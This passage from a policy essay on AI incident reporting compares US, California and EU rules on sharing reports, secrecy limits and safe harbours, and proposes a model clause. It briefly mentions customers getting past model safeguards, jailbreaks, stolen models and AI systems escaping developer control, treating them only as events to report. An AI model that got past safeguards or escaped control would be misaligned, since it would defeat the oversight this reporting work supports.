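Changing "may" to "must" in the sharing clauses would help when some part of government knew about a danger but had no duty to pass it on. The police who foiled the biological plot would have to tell the civilian AI authority that a customer had got past a model's safeguards. The authority would have to send a report of a stolen model to the agencies that track foreign spies.

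Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department decide whether to share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the bill's limits on use would still apply to the shared information. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on federal sharing with states, because a state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the federal government. If California's attorney general opted in, the state would still learn of incidents that developers reported to the federal government instead of to California.

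The drawback of forwarding reports is paperwork and confusion. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the federal government's finding that 22 agencies require cyber incident reports and only three accept another agency's form. Healey argues that governments should first decide what action each report is meant to support. For forwarding, this suggests a single form and a short warning that names the product, version and fault. Police could send the warning without handing over evidence, and could delay it briefly if a suspect was still free.

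Intelligence agencies are a harder case because they may want to exploit a flaw instead of fixing it. The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw. Congress could require the same decision, with a deadline, for flaws that AI companies report. GovAI's last recommendation goes further for faults in the models themselves. Under it, developers would have to plan repairs, officials would check that they make them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

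### An end date, an override and minimum statistics

OES can keep an incident report from the public forever under California's law, which is longer than federal classification normally lasts. An official who classifies a federal document must normally set a date for its release, often ten years away and usually no more than 25.

A legislator could set a time limit of, say, five years, after which OES would have to justify withholding each part of a report. That would suit the chlorine report but not the pathogen test, since instructions for making a weapon are no safer after five years. A public-interest override would work sooner. If people died after three unheeded warnings, their families could ask a judge to order the release of those warnings without the technical details. The override would add court and legal costs, though probably in very few cases.

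Requiring minimum statistics would be even less demanding. Lawmakers could require OES to publish the number of reports, the type of each incident, the harm, and the number of cases it left out for security reasons. Readers would then at least know that cases had been left out. Regular counting is feasible, since NIS2 requires national authorities to send the EU's cybersecurity agency an anonymised summary of incidents, including near misses, every three months.

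Laws can protect companies from some uses of a report without hiding it from every reader. This is a good answer to the usual objection that companies will write less if outsiders may one day read their reports. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report close calls to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Wei and Heim draw lessons for AI from nine such systems, including the difference between reporting to a regulator and to an agency with no power to punish. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours of this kind before adopting them permanently.

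Moran's bill goes much further. It would bar a report from being used as evidence against the developer in civil and criminal cases, and would bar any government from using it to regulate the developer. Another sentence lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to public safety. If Commerce learned from a report that a safeguard had failed, it isn't clear whether it could order a repair, because the order could count as either regulation or prevention.

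### The case for keeping or widening the exemptions

The people who want fewer recipients are right that every extra copy adds risk. If each office that holds the pathogen report has an independent 2% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach rises to nearly 10% with five offices. Security agencies can be breached too. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, kept chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence of theft but had to warn the plants that it was possible. A leaked warning about a chatbot's bad targeting advice would be embarrassing, but a leaked method for spreading a pathogen could kill people and would be impossible to recall.

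There is also a case for widening the exclusions. If the state laws excluded all federal activity, a Pentagon supplier would not have to guess whether a strike was lawful. New York and Illinois could add California's contract clause, so that a supplier would not have to choose between breaking a contract and breaking the law. Developers might then be more willing to show unfinished models to armed forces, which matters if dangerous faults are found through early testing by soldiers.

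The Frontier Model Forum's concern that reporting duties could discourage candour also deserves weight. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which the forum says has led to concrete safety improvements. If telling a competitor about a new jailbreak created a legal duty to tell a regulator, a company's lawyers might advise against sharing it. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the duty on what the company knows, regardless of whether it has shared it. The forum also warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, which is a good reason to allow a brief first notice and a fuller one later.

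These are strong arguments for keeping dangerous details in few hands, as the model clause below does, but they are weaker arguments for withholding the fact that a product has failed. A sentence naming a product and its fault would give a thief little help. Withholding even that has an odd result under the forum's arrangement. The San Francisco company could tell its competitors about the pathogen test while no government knew, because in May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Widening the federal exclusion would spare developers the question about lawfulness, but it would also keep the civilian authority from learning about the unlawful strike. Letting developers report the incident and leave out the secrets, as NIS2 does, would spare them the same question, and the authority would lose less information.

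### A model clause

A short clause could combine the more workable parts of these proposals:

1. A developer must tell the civilian authority within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its AI system has caused death, serious injury or serious damage, has escaped its control, or has been stolen. The same applies if a test shows that the system can give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that the developer's earlier systems could not give. It does not matter whether the developer has released the system.
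2. The report may leave out details that national security requires the government to keep secret. It must still give the date, the product, the version and the kind of failure, unless a minister certifies that even these must stay secret. A certificate lasts one year, and a judge with access to the evidence may cancel it.
3. If a military or security body finds a dangerous fault in a product that civilians also use, it must tell the authority the product, the version and the fault within 72 hours. It need not say where or why it was using the product.
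4. The authority and the security agencies must warn each other of any danger that the other is responsible for preventing. Only cleared staff with a need to know may read details that could help someone build a weapon.
5. The authority must publish the yearly number of reports and certificates. After five years, it must release each report on request, except for any part that would still be dangerous.

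No single legislature could enact all of this everywhere. Congress could apply it to both developers and the Pentagon, with a cabinet secretary signing the certificates. The European Union could adopt the duty for developers, and national parliaments could adopt the one for their militaries. California could adopt the first and last paragraphs for civilian work but could not order a federal agency to give it information.

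In the biological test example, the graders conclude on a Monday afternoon that the unreleased model performs at an expert level, which none of the company's earlier models did, so the company must report by Thursday afternoon. Its first notice can be two sentences long. A cleared biologist then reads the test record, and the authority warns the agencies responsible for biological defence. The public sees one more report in the yearly total. If the company had run the test under a secret defence contract, it could leave out the programme's name, but it could leave out the result only if the government obtained a certificate. The clause doesn't work if the company never runs the test, so the law also needs a separate duty to test. The clause also leaves room for argument over what "expert" means, and a company might be tempted to hire stricter graders to avoid reporting.

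The shared face recognition software is a harder case. In March soldiers shoot a driver after a false match. The company must report the death as soon as it has good reason to believe that its software was a cause, and the army must report the fault once it finds it. The authority can then ask the police to stop using that version. Whether this prevents the injury in May depends on how quickly the army traces the shooting to the software. A three-month inquiry would be too slow. The army might also want a certificate, arguing that naming the product would tell bombers which system to fool. A judge could fairly question that argument, because the company openly sells the same software to the police.
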